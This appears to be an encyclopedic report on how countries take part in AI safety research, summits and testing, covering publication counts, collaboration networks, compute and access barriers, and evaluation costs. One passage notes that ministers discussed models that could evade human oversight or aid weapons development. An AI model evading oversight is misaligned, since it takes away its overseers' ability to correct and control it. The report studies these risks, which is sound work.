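# International Participation in AI Safety Research and in the Scientific Assessment of AI

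## What it means to take part in AI safety science

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail, how people misuse them, and how to prevent both. Most of it comes from the few countries that also build the most capable systems, while people use those systems almost everywhere. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them from outside the United States. Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was promoting American AI, but his figures also illustrate the gap between where safety research is done and where AI is used.

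The means to build such systems are found in far fewer places. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) write that the computing power, data and expertise are mostly in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, with China as the notable exception. Other countries adopt the systems these few make, and they argue that these systems often work worse where conditions differ from those the developers had in mind.

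Harm from AI also crosses borders. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), produced at the first government summit on AI safety, describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". A nurse in Lagos whose hospital adopts a chatbot has a stake in whether anyone tested it on patients like hers, but she normally has no way to find out, let alone take part in the testing.

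### What governments mean by "safety"

The Bletchley signatories worried that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, could do serious damage if people deliberately misused it or if it acted against its makers' intentions. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern. The declaration lists fairness, bias and privacy separately, among other matters that need attention. Some researchers would put all of these under "safety" and some only the frontier risks, so two counts of "AI safety papers" can measure different things.

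Governments also differ in how they approach AI risk. Chatham House, a London policy institute, reported in *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) that Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union shared an approach rooted in rights and democratic values, though they disagreed about how to grade risks and what to demand of developers. It said China defined risk more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. If a chatbot produces politically forbidden text, a regulator concerned with social stability would treat the text as a safety failure, while one concerned with individual rights might see the censorship as the failure. However, according to Okolo and Raji, China's 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework* also calls for equitable and transparent AI.

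The African Union's continental strategy, from the same year, has yet another emphasis. Okolo and Raji report four groups of risk in it: environmental harm, including electronic waste and data centres' water consumption; system-level problems, such as bias and weak data protection; structural problems, such as unemployment and unequal access; and threats to African values and knowledge. Someone who thinks first of engineered pathogens when they hear "AI safety" might not recognise these risks as part of the same subject.

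The American position has changed since Chatham House wrote in mid-2024. Kratsios argued in 2026 that a policy focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He still favoured protections for children, workers and intellectual property, and he advertised American systems as robust and secure. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it still convenes an international network of such institutes, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

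Chatham House expects states will never fully agree on a definition of AI safety, but holds that they can cooperate anyway. This seems right for narrow technical questions. Two governments can both want to know whether a model helps someone build a weapon, even if they disagree about what social stability requires. The definition matters more earlier, when somebody decides which questions to ask.

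### Four ways to take part

A scientist can take part in AI safety science by doing safety research, signing a declaration or research agenda, helping to write a scientific assessment, or joining in testing. Discussions of "inclusion" tend not to distinguish between these activities, although a country may be strong in one and absent from the rest.

Researchers contribute questions, methods or findings. Research needs less official permission than the other activities. Its influence is slow and easy to underrate, because whoever chooses the question also decides what counts as a failure. For example, nobody knows whether a model's safeguards work in Hausa until someone chooses to test them in that language. However, ministers and developers do not have to act on published results. The Bletchley signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on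 frontier AI safety, but their declaration gave it no budget or list of members.

Signatories add their name, and whatever authority they have, to a text. The text may be a declaration of principle or a research agenda, an agreed list of the problems researchers think should come first. The people who draft it have most of the influence. Those who receive a finished text can only sign or decline, and declining matters only when they are prominent. Governments signed the summit texts described below, and scientists have also issued their own, including the Manhattan Declaration of 2024.

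In a scientific assessment, appointed experts summarise existing research for governments without doing new experiments. Contributors judge which studies deserve weight, how confident the wording should be, and where the experts disagree. Their judgements can influence policy. Leaders at the second summit, in Seoul, stated their intention to use assessments such as the International AI Safety Report to guide and align their policies, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the interim edition of that report, which drew on scientists from 30 countries. Chatham House credits that edition with stating its uncertainties openly and not pushing a single definition of safety. The UN General Assembly has since appointed its own 40-member scientific panel.

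Chatham House also warns that politicians can co-opt, reframe or blame expert advice. An assessment can only summarise existing research, so a region with few published studies will get little coverage in it, however many of its scientists sit on the panel.

Testing is the most practical of the four. In joint testing, institutes in several countries run the same safety tests on the same models and compare results. The leaders in Seoul said this kind of cooperation might include sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets, and setting up common technical resources. Their ministers added that test methods need to take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and here an institute outside the main AI countries has knowledge that the others lack. Testers have influence because a developer can act on a result about a particular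 model. Testing is also the hardest of the four activities to enter, since a tester needs staff, equipment and access to the model, and the leaders in Seoul spoke only of a network "among key partners".

### Being invited, being consulted and deciding

Participants in any of these activities may have more or less power. An invited participant has a seat and perhaps a speaking slot. A consulted participant sees a draft or plan while it can still change, and is asked for an opinion that the organisers can ignore. A participant who helps to decide can set the question, rewrite the text or stop it. A rough way to tell these levels apart is to ask what happens when the participant objects.

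Okolo and Raji make the distinction central to their criticism of AI governance. They argue that inclusion should mean a significant role in originating international agreements, not just observing meetings or signing what others have drafted. Their cases are less clear-cut, because helping to draft an agreement and formally joining it are separate, and neither guarantees the other. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all helped negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, but none of them had signed it by July 2025. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, without being members.

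Those who originate an initiative can still lack influence over AI development elsewhere. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted an AI summit that produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 member states endorsed. African governments clearly made the decisions, but only about African policy, and the declaration gives them no say over how a company in California tests its next model. A scientist choosing between a minor role in a powerful body and a leading role in a weaker one faces the same trade-off between influence and control on a smaller scale.

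### The summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. All of the resulting texts are statements of intent rather than treaties.

| Text | Signatories | China | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | no | yes | yes |
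| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | no | yes | yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | yes | no | no |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | yes | yes | yes |

The Bletchley Park summit was a closed meeting about risk. The participants included Brazil, India, Indonesia and three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). New Zealand joined the summit's declaration a year later. The British government told Parliament that the summit had two other results, a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio and a new AI Safety Institute that would test models.

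South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the Seoul summit, which had two tiers. A small group of wealthy countries, none of them African or Latin American, signed the leaders' texts and announced the ambition to build a network for safety science. More countries took part in the ministers' session. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024) lists representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN, all participants in the International AI Safety Report. *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024) reports that China joined the talks but did not sign the ministers' statement.

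At Seoul, the leaders also changed the stated aim, describing safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The ministers still discussed specific dangers, such as models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. They planned to work out thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit.

The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. The version published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities, including access to AI, jobs, environmental sustainability and avoiding market concentration. The word "safe" appears in one of them, in a list of adjectives. Seven African countries signed, more than twice as many as at Bletchley. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives a total of 61 signatory countries and regional blocs, one more than the Canadian list.

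Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the UK government said it agreed with much of the text but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and a serious treatment of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that he found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that growth should come before safety and that heavy regulation could kill the industry.

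The New Delhi summit was much larger. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000 and calls the event more of a tradeshow than a policy conference. The New Delhi Declaration was first endorsed by 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists Russia and Saudi Arabia among them. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration's seven themes include affordable access, economic growth, skills, energy efficiency and "Secure & Trusted AI", but the words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the text reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*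 (2026).

Wider participation may have diluted the safety agenda, but four summits are too few to separate its effect from that of the change in US government in January 2025. The timing fits wider participation, and Brookings connects the new emphasis with a fear in much of the world of missing out on AI. But the new US government pushed in the same direction for its own reasons. Kratsios praised Vance for turning the conversation "from safety to opportunity" and dismissed the later renaming of the summits as possibly cosmetic. The American endorsement in New Delhi is weak evidence of a change in the US position, because Kratsios told the delegates that same week that his government totally rejects global governance of AI. Brookings reads the signature more narrowly, as a possible openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

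### The Global Majority and its edges

"Global Majority" here means the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania outside the richest group. The phrase originally described people. By 2003, Rosemary Campbell-Stephens, who worked on training school leaders, was using it instead of "ethnic minority" for people of African, Asian, indigenous, Latin American or mixed heritage, who make up roughly three quarters of humanity. Okolo and Raji keep some of that meaning in their definition, which covers countries in the same five regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have racialised as minorities.

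The older term "Global South" overlaps with "Global Majority" and is no more precise. *The Rebirth of the Global South* (2025) finds no consensus on its meaning and at least five approaches in the literature. Wealthy places are hard to classify under either term. Okolo and Raji at one point list Saudi Arabia and Hong Kong among Global Majority participants, but a definition by income would exclude both.

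China is hard to classify. It lies in Asia and calls itself a developing country, and in August 2023 Xi Jinping described it as a member of the Global South. According to The Diplomat (2024), however, Beijing probably has its own definition of the term, at odds with those of India and the West. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the label gives China legitimacy in its rivalry with the United States and gives other countries leverage to reform global governance. Yet China is also one of the two leading AI powers. Okolo and Raji include it in the Global Majority but repeatedly have to treat it as an exception, because it dominates measures such as patents. They cite figures showing that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. Any figure for the Global Majority's share of AI research can therefore change greatly depending on whether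 it includes China.

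## Where AI safety research is done and who works with whom

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts AI safety articles by the country where their authors work. From 2019 to 2024, authors at American organisations wrote or co-wrote 11,829 articles, 21% of those it found. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772, or 12%, and no other country passed 5%.

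### Safety articles by country

The figures below come from ETO's *Research Almanac*, a website last updated in August 2026. The last two columns cover only highly cited articles, meaning the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of articles | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Share of highly cited articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
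| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 35.5 | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 32.3 | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 37.8 | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 13 | 100 | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 39.8 | 209 | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 50.9 | 230 | 4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2% | 32 | outside top ten | outside top ten |
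| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 2% | 25.5 | 100 | 2% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 2% | 26.9 | outside top ten | outside top ten |

Singapore (165 articles) and South Korea (99) replace France and Japan in the top ten for highly cited articles. No African or Latin American country appears in either top ten.

India published nearly sixteen times as many AI safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, but other researchers rarely cite them, partly because recent articles have had little time to collect citations. Even when articles are compared only with others from the same year, about 4% of India's rank as highly cited, against 14% of American and Chinese articles and 19% of Australian ones.

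Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh published the most safety articles of any organisation (646), followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing (588). Tsinghua leads on highly cited articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, although Carnegie Mellon's average more than twice as many citations.

The United States leads China by more in safety research than in some other parts of AI. In research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, China is slightly ahead, with 19% of articles compared with 18% for the United States, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at only about 2% of all AI research, based on articles from 2018 to 2023.

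### How far to trust the shares

ETO defines AI safety broadly in these counts, as any research aimed mainly at making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, explainability, resistance to malicious inputs and alignment with human values, but excludes most research on privacy and public policy. A count limited to catastrophic risks from frontier AI would include far fewer articles, and the ranking of countries might be different.

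A computer program identifies safety research, using what it learned from 2,806 articles that staff labelled as safety research or not after reading their titles and abstracts. ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database reports that 73.1% of the articles the program identifies were also labelled as safety research by a human, and that the program finds 79.8% of the articles with that human label. When a second group of researchers relabelled 256 of the articles, their labels agreed with the first set 75% of the time. Errors of this size matter little for comparing countries if they are spread evenly, but they matter a lot if, for example, the program handles one country's typical topics worse than another's.

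The counts cover only articles with an English title or abstract, and they exclude unpublished work inside companies and armed forces. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac says that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, and it advises particular care with figures for China. The true Chinese total is therefore higher than 6,772 by an unknown amount.

An article counts once for each country where at least one of its authors works, so a paper from Texas and Tokyo counts for both the United States and Japan. An article with no recorded affiliation counts for no country but stays in the total, which lowers every country's share. The published figures imply a total of about 56,000 articles, but the ten countries in the table add up to fewer than 32,000, even with joint papers counted more than once. Some of the remaining articles come from other countries,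 and some have no recorded country. If a quarter of all articles had no recorded country, for example, the American share of the rest would be 28% instead of 21%.

### Why an earlier count gave the United States 40%

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published in 2024, found that 40% of about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors. A year later, the American share was 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, and it is now 21%. China's share was 12% each time.

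Faster growth outside the United States explains only part of this. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives roughly 12,000 American articles in the first count, 13,500 in the second and 11,829 in the third. The third number should have been higher than the second, because that count replaced 2018 with 2024 and American output was rising.

The database changed in between. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for identifying authors' organisations and countries, and warns that corrections lowered some publication counts. ETO also dropped Web of Science, a large commercial source. This removed about 7% of all publications, but ETO found that the loss was spread fairly evenly across regions. The announcement doesn't discuss the American share of safety research, but corrected affiliations are the most likely reason the American count fell.

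The earlier drop, from 40% to 30%, came before that overhaul and is harder to explain, because the Chinese and European shares hardly changed. Either the rest of the world gained about ten percentage points in a single year, which seems unlikely, or more of the articles had no recorded country.

So the American role in safety research has not necessarily halved. The ratio of American to Chinese articles is a better guide, because articles with no country listed don't directly affect it. It fell from 3.3 in the first count to about 1.7 in the third. The overhaul may have contributed to this fall too, but the growth rates in the table, which all come from the current database, also show China catching up.

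The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a Chinese project introduced by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, puts the two countries nearly level. It counts 9,521 safety publications for China and 9,319 for the United States, or 28.8% and 28.1% of the total for 40 countries. Its researchers searched a computer science bibliography for keywords and treated privacy and data security as a main branch of AI safety, whereas ETO mostly excludes privacy. Using the 40-country total raises every country's percentage but can't change their order, so the difference from ETO's ranking must come from what each project counted as safety research and where it looked.

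### Who leads research on AI bias

Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at a research centre in Nepal, studied one part of the field more closely. For *Whose fairness?*, they examined 692 papers on bias in AI systems, nearly all from 2015 or later. They recorded every author's country and, separately, the country of the first author, who in this field has usually led the work.

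American researchers were first authors of 337 papers, or 48.7%. China followed with 51, the United Kingdom with 47, Germany with 39 and India with 20. The American share rises to 56% if it includes every paper with at least one American author, as in the ETO counts.

The team used the Gini coefficient to summarise how unevenly the 52 contributing countries shared the first-authored papers. It is 0 when every country has the same number of papers and approaches 1 when one country has them all. The coefficient is the average gap in paper counts between each country and every country on the list, itself included, divided by twice the average number of papers per country.

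Suppose four countries publish 20 papers between them. If each publishes five, every gap is zero, so the coefficient is zero. If one country publishes 17 and the others publish one each, six of the sixteen pairings have a gap of 16 papers and the other ten have none, so the average gap is 6. Dividing that by 10, which is twice the average of 5 papers per country, gives a coefficient of 0.6.

The coefficient for bias research is 0.78, which indicates a very uneven distribution across countries, and it excludes countries with no papers. If the list were extended to 193 countries and the 141 added had no papers, the coefficient would be about 0.94.

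The American lead is greatest in general work on fairness, where US-based first authors wrote 58.3% of the papers. Researchers in this area develop the definitions and tests of fairness that people in medicine or language technology later apply. In health, the American share is lower, at 45.2%. First authors in China wrote 17.2% of papers on bias in language models but only 1.3% of those on general fairness.

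Shrestha and colleagues drew mainly on English-language databases that over-represent journals and conferences in rich countries, which may explain some of the imbalance. They expect wider coverage to change the size of the imbalance but not its direction. That seems right for the gap between the United States and, say, Nigeria, but less certain for China, because the two larger counts differ so much on China.

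### Who writes papers with whom

Publication counts don't show whether scientists in different countries work together. Counts of joint papers do, but large countries have many joint papers with almost every other country. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) tried to separate close partnerships from the effect of size, using 1,992,760 AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. For each year, they built a network linking countries that published together, with each link weighted by the number of joint papers.

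A country that writes fewer papers with a partner may still have the closer relationship with it. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 papers with France, and Tunisia wrote 52. But France accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's 352 international collaborations and about 5% of Italy's 3,630.

Percentages alone don't settle the matter, because France is a big producer and would figure in many countries' joint papers anyway. So the researchers asked how many joint papers two countries would have if partnerships formed at random. They generated 500 random networks for each year. On average, these kept each country's number of partner countries and its total number of joint papers, and everything else was left to chance. The comparison gives a z-score for each pair of countries:

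z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

The standard deviation measures how much the number of joint papers varies from one random network to the next. Suppose Tunisia and France had an average of 30 joint papers in the random networks, with a standard deviation of 10 (these two numbers are invented). The real figure of 52 would then have a z-score of 2.2. The researchers called a tie significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021. With thousands of possible pairs, a few could pass this test by luck, though averaging over five years makes that less likely.

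By this measure the United States had 46 significant partners across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had a similar total number of international collaborations but only 17 significant partners, mostly neighbours or countries with old connections to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. South American countries formed a close cluster, as did Arab countries. The United Kingdom, Germany, Italy and France had significant ties with smaller European neighbours but not with each other.

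There was no significant tie between the United States and China, although they have written more joint papers than any other pair of countries since 2008 and the number has kept rising. That number is still lower than the random networks predict for two countries that collaborate so much, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021. Distance and language, which the random networks do not account for, could explain why the shortfall exists, but they are a poor explanation for its growth because neither changed.

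Gallo and colleagues also tracked how each country's ties with the United States and China changed over those years, using citations as well as joint papers. Among the 30 most productive countries, the six that moved closer to both were all rich: France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel. The United Kingdom and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. Brazil and Russia moved closer to China but showed no clear trend with the United States.

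These classifications describe how a country's ties changed, which can differ from how strong those ties are. India's tie with the United States weakened a great deal but was still significant at the end of the period. A few classifications also depend on the method. Australia moved only towards China in the main analysis but towards both China and the United States in a variant.

The network covers all AI research, of which safety is a small part, and safety researchers may choose their partners differently from other AI researchers. The papers end in 2021, before the first safety summit. China now leads in the number of AI publications and in citations, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the university's yearly survey of AI.

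The most common pairing among the bias papers was the United States with the United Kingdom (29 joint papers), followed by the United States with Canada (17), Germany (14) and China (13). The United States and China are the leading pair in AI as a whole but only the fourth here. Still, those 13 papers are more than a fifth of the 60 to which Chinese researchers contributed, so American co-authors matter a good deal to China's small presence in this field. Countries in South Asia, Africa and Latin America hardly appear among the joint papers.

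### Who takes part in governance

Participation in international AI governance is also uneven. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, examined the 193 UN member states' participation in seven non-UN initiatives. Seven countries had joined all of them, 44 had joined one or two, and 118 had joined none.

The seven initiatives were:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
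- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministers' text from the Seoul summit (2024)

The seven countries that joined all seven initiatives are the members of the G7, namely Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. This first half of the result comes from the choice of initiatives, because one of them was a G7 statement that no other country could have joined.

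The figure of 118 doesn't have this flaw, because joining just one of the seven was enough to keep a state out of the count, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts had signatories well beyond the rich world. The 118 include 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They include only one of the 23 Eastern European states and none of the 29 in the group of Western European states and their close partners.

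The advisory body did not count UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, or purely regional efforts, although these countries do take part in such initiatives. Membership of the African Union or the European Union alone did not make a country a participant. The figure therefore measures absence from arrangements that mostly began among richer countries, and some of the 118 may still have an active AI policy at home or in their region.

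The *Global Index for AI Safety* found much wider participation in a different sample. Of the 40 countries it checked against ten initiatives, only five had joined none: Argentina, Denmark, Malaysia, Peru and Thailand. But South Africa is the only African country among the 40, so most of the states in the UN's 118 were not in the sample. The index also defines joining broadly. It credits ten countries, including Colombia, Russia and South Africa, only for the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 2023 open letter signed by individuals rather than governments. Only the United States is credited with all ten initiatives. China has seven, including all three meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of talks between scientists.

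Both samples predate the New Delhi Declaration, whose 91 endorsements would probably lower the figure of 118. In July 2026 the UN held a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states. Attending this two-day meeting would not by itself make a state a participant in the advisory body's figures, which count only states that endorsed a text or helped to draft one.

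## What keeps scientists out

Different scientists are kept out of AI safety research for different reasons. A researcher at a university in Uganda may have no money for computing time. One at the Chinese company Huawei has far better equipment, but for four days in March 2026 a leading AI conference appeared to have barred her employer. Cheaper computing would help the researcher in Uganda but not the one at Huawei.

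### Computing power

Researchers need computing power to train and run AI systems. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

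These figures show where the machines are but not who can use them. Companies produced 91% of the notable models, so an academic in Ohio may also struggle to get time on a large cluster, though she has more alternatives than an academic in Kampala.

In Africa, only 5% of the AI research community has enough compute for complex tasks, according to *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025). The other 95% rely on limited free tools. African researchers wait six days to try a change and see the result, while researchers in G7 countries wait 30 minutes, a 288-fold difference. The gap depends heavily on the task and the teams, but even one a tenth as large would seriously handicap experimental work.

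Power cuts are a further obstacle. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* reports an average of 87 blackouts a year in Sub-Saharan African countries, compared with one in North America. In 2022, only 51.5% of Sub-Saharan Africans had electricity. Universities probably do better than these averages because most are in cities, but a long experiment that loses power has to restart from its last saved point.

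*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a world divided into a "Compute North" with chips for training models, a "Compute South" with chips for running them, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. It argues that lack of compute is the first barrier, because a country can't train a large model without the hardware, even if it improves education and reforms regulation. This is convincing for building models, but testing them takes much less compute, and countries in the Compute South already have the kind of chip that most tests need.

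The free tools that most African researchers rely on are a partial remedy because they let people learn and run small experiments. But *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that companies can restrict, slow down or withdraw these tools at any time. Most of the more ambitious remedies are still proposals. The UN panel suggests compute credits for local developers and coalitions of countries that pool their resources, and the UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI.

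### Access to the models

Researchers with enough compute still need access to models they can test. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the companies that build frontier models also design most of the methods for evaluating the models' safety, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. University researchers outside the main AI countries can usually only enter requests into the public product and read its answers.

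Public access is enough to find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili, but not to study what happens inside the model. For example, some researchers train a small program to predict whether a model is being honest from its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This requires access to those numbers. Relying on public access also makes results harder to check, because a developer may replace the model before anyone repeats the experiment.

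Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, consider "structured access" as one option for countries that can't build their own models. The developer keeps the model on its own machines and lets outsiders use it under agreed conditions. This could give outsiders much more access than the public product does. It also addresses the security and commercial worries that make developers reluctant to share, though the developer still decides who gets access.

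Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove that veto. The UN panel notes that sensitive data can stay in the country and that the producer can't revoke access later. Researchers can also read the model's activations. But other people can remove the model's safeguards, and its producer can't monitor or stop misuse.

### Money and jobs

Africa has about 236 researchers per million people, compared with a world average of 1,516 and a European figure of 4,240, according to *What effective AI capability investment looks like*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post adds that even the larger grants available are capped at around £25,000 over three years. It also cites a long-run analysis of neuroscience, which found that most African countries get more of their funding for the field from abroad than at home. If AI safety follows the same pattern, foreign funders will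 have a large say in what African scientists study.

Money is also a problem in better-funded places. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts in AI safety and ethics what stops them from doing research with human participants. They ranked lack of time first, followed by funding and access to participants. Time and funding are hard to separate, since funding a position largely means paying for someone's time, and waiting for a grant decision takes time. These barriers affected junior researchers most, because they depend on their immediate surroundings for access and legitimacy. Some also described gendered barriers to establishing themselves in highly theoretical groups.

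One participant who reviews grant applications saw promising movement towards funding research on the social aspects of AI. This is one person's impression, but equipment for such research often costs less than equipment for work on large models, so a change in what funders accept could matter more to a poor university than a modest increase in funders' budgets.

### What one evaluation would cost

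Suppose a university group in a low-income country wants to test a commercial model. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. This example assumes prices of $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes.

The simpler test checks whether the model refuses harmful requests. The group writes 1,000 requests, translates them into four languages and sends each version three times, which gives 12,000 answers. If a request averages 500 tokens and an answer 1,000, the model reads 6 million tokens and writes 12 million, which costs $330. A second model, at the same prices, grades the answers by reading each request and answer and writing a 200-token verdict. Grading adds $150, for a total of $480.

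An agent test, in which the model carries out a long task such as finding and using a weakness in a practice computer network, costs much more. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, with five attempts at each and 100 steps per attempt. At each step the model rereads what has happened so far, on average 50,000 tokens, and writes 500. It then reads 5 million tokens per attempt and 2.5 billion over all 500 attempts.

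| | Refusal test | Agent test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 12,000 answers | 500 attempts |
| Tokens read | 24 million | 2.5 billion |
| Tokens written | 14.4 million | 25 million |
| Cost for one model | $480 | $13,125 |
| Share of one year's grant | 4% | 121% |

The last row uses the £25,000 grant, which comes to about $10,800 a year when converted at an assumed $1.30 to the pound and spread evenly over three years. Testing three models for refusals would cost $1,440. Running the agent test on all three would cost more than the whole three-year grant. A discount for text the model has already processed could greatly reduce the cost of the agent test, but longer tasks or more attempts would increase it.

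The grant must also pay for labour. If a researcher spends two minutes checking each of the 12,000 answers, the work takes 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks. Labour could easily cost more than the model in the refusal test.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds two reasons why testing can cost some researchers more. Providers charge in US dollars, so if the local currency loses a fifth of its value, the same test costs 25% more in local money. Speakers of languages with little digital text also pay more for the same amount of useful output, partly because models tend to break text in these languages into more tokens. If a language needs twice as many tokens as English, the charge for using the model doubles.

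On these assumptions, a poor university can afford to test chatbots but has little chance of testing agents regularly. This matters because evaluation is moving towards agents. The UN panel notes that realistic test environments cost more to build than quizzes, and that few organisations have invested enough in them.

### Safety research that needs little compute

Much useful work is affordable. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) sets out an agenda for researchers and students in the Global South who have little compute and scarce data. It includes tests grounded in local culture, records of which answers local people prefer, and projects in which communities define the harms themselves. It also proposes ways to adjust a model's behaviour with little compute by changing only a small fraction of its parameters, the numbers set during training.

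| Research | Main needs | Does an open-weight model help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing answers in a local language | Speakers, requests, a small budget | Yes, though commercial models need testing too |
| Studying how people use or misuse AI | Participants and time | Only a little |
| Adjusting a small model's safety behaviour | One or a few chips | Yes, it is essential |
| Studying a model's internal workings | Chips and the model's parameters | Yes, it is essential |
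| Testing agents on long tasks | A large budget and skilled engineers | Partly |
| Training a frontier model | A very large cluster | Hardly at all |

Whether scientists can run a model depends heavily on its size. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good graphics card. One with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, which requires thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Few universities in low-income countries could run the larger model, even though anyone may download it.

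Small models are good for developing methods, and a flaw found in one is worth looking for in other models. But studying small models reveals little about dangerous abilities that only the largest models have. Tests on an open-weight model also cannot show whether the filters around a closed commercial product work. Open weights therefore let more people do safety research without giving them much oversight of frontier AI companies.

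### Researchers who move away

Even when a country trains AI researchers, many of them leave. In *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 researchers who had papers accepted in 2025 by the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). They treated the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin.

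Of the 411 researchers who took their first degree in India, 10% worked there, the lowest share of any region in the data, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. The share was 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea, 69% for China and 60% for Europe.

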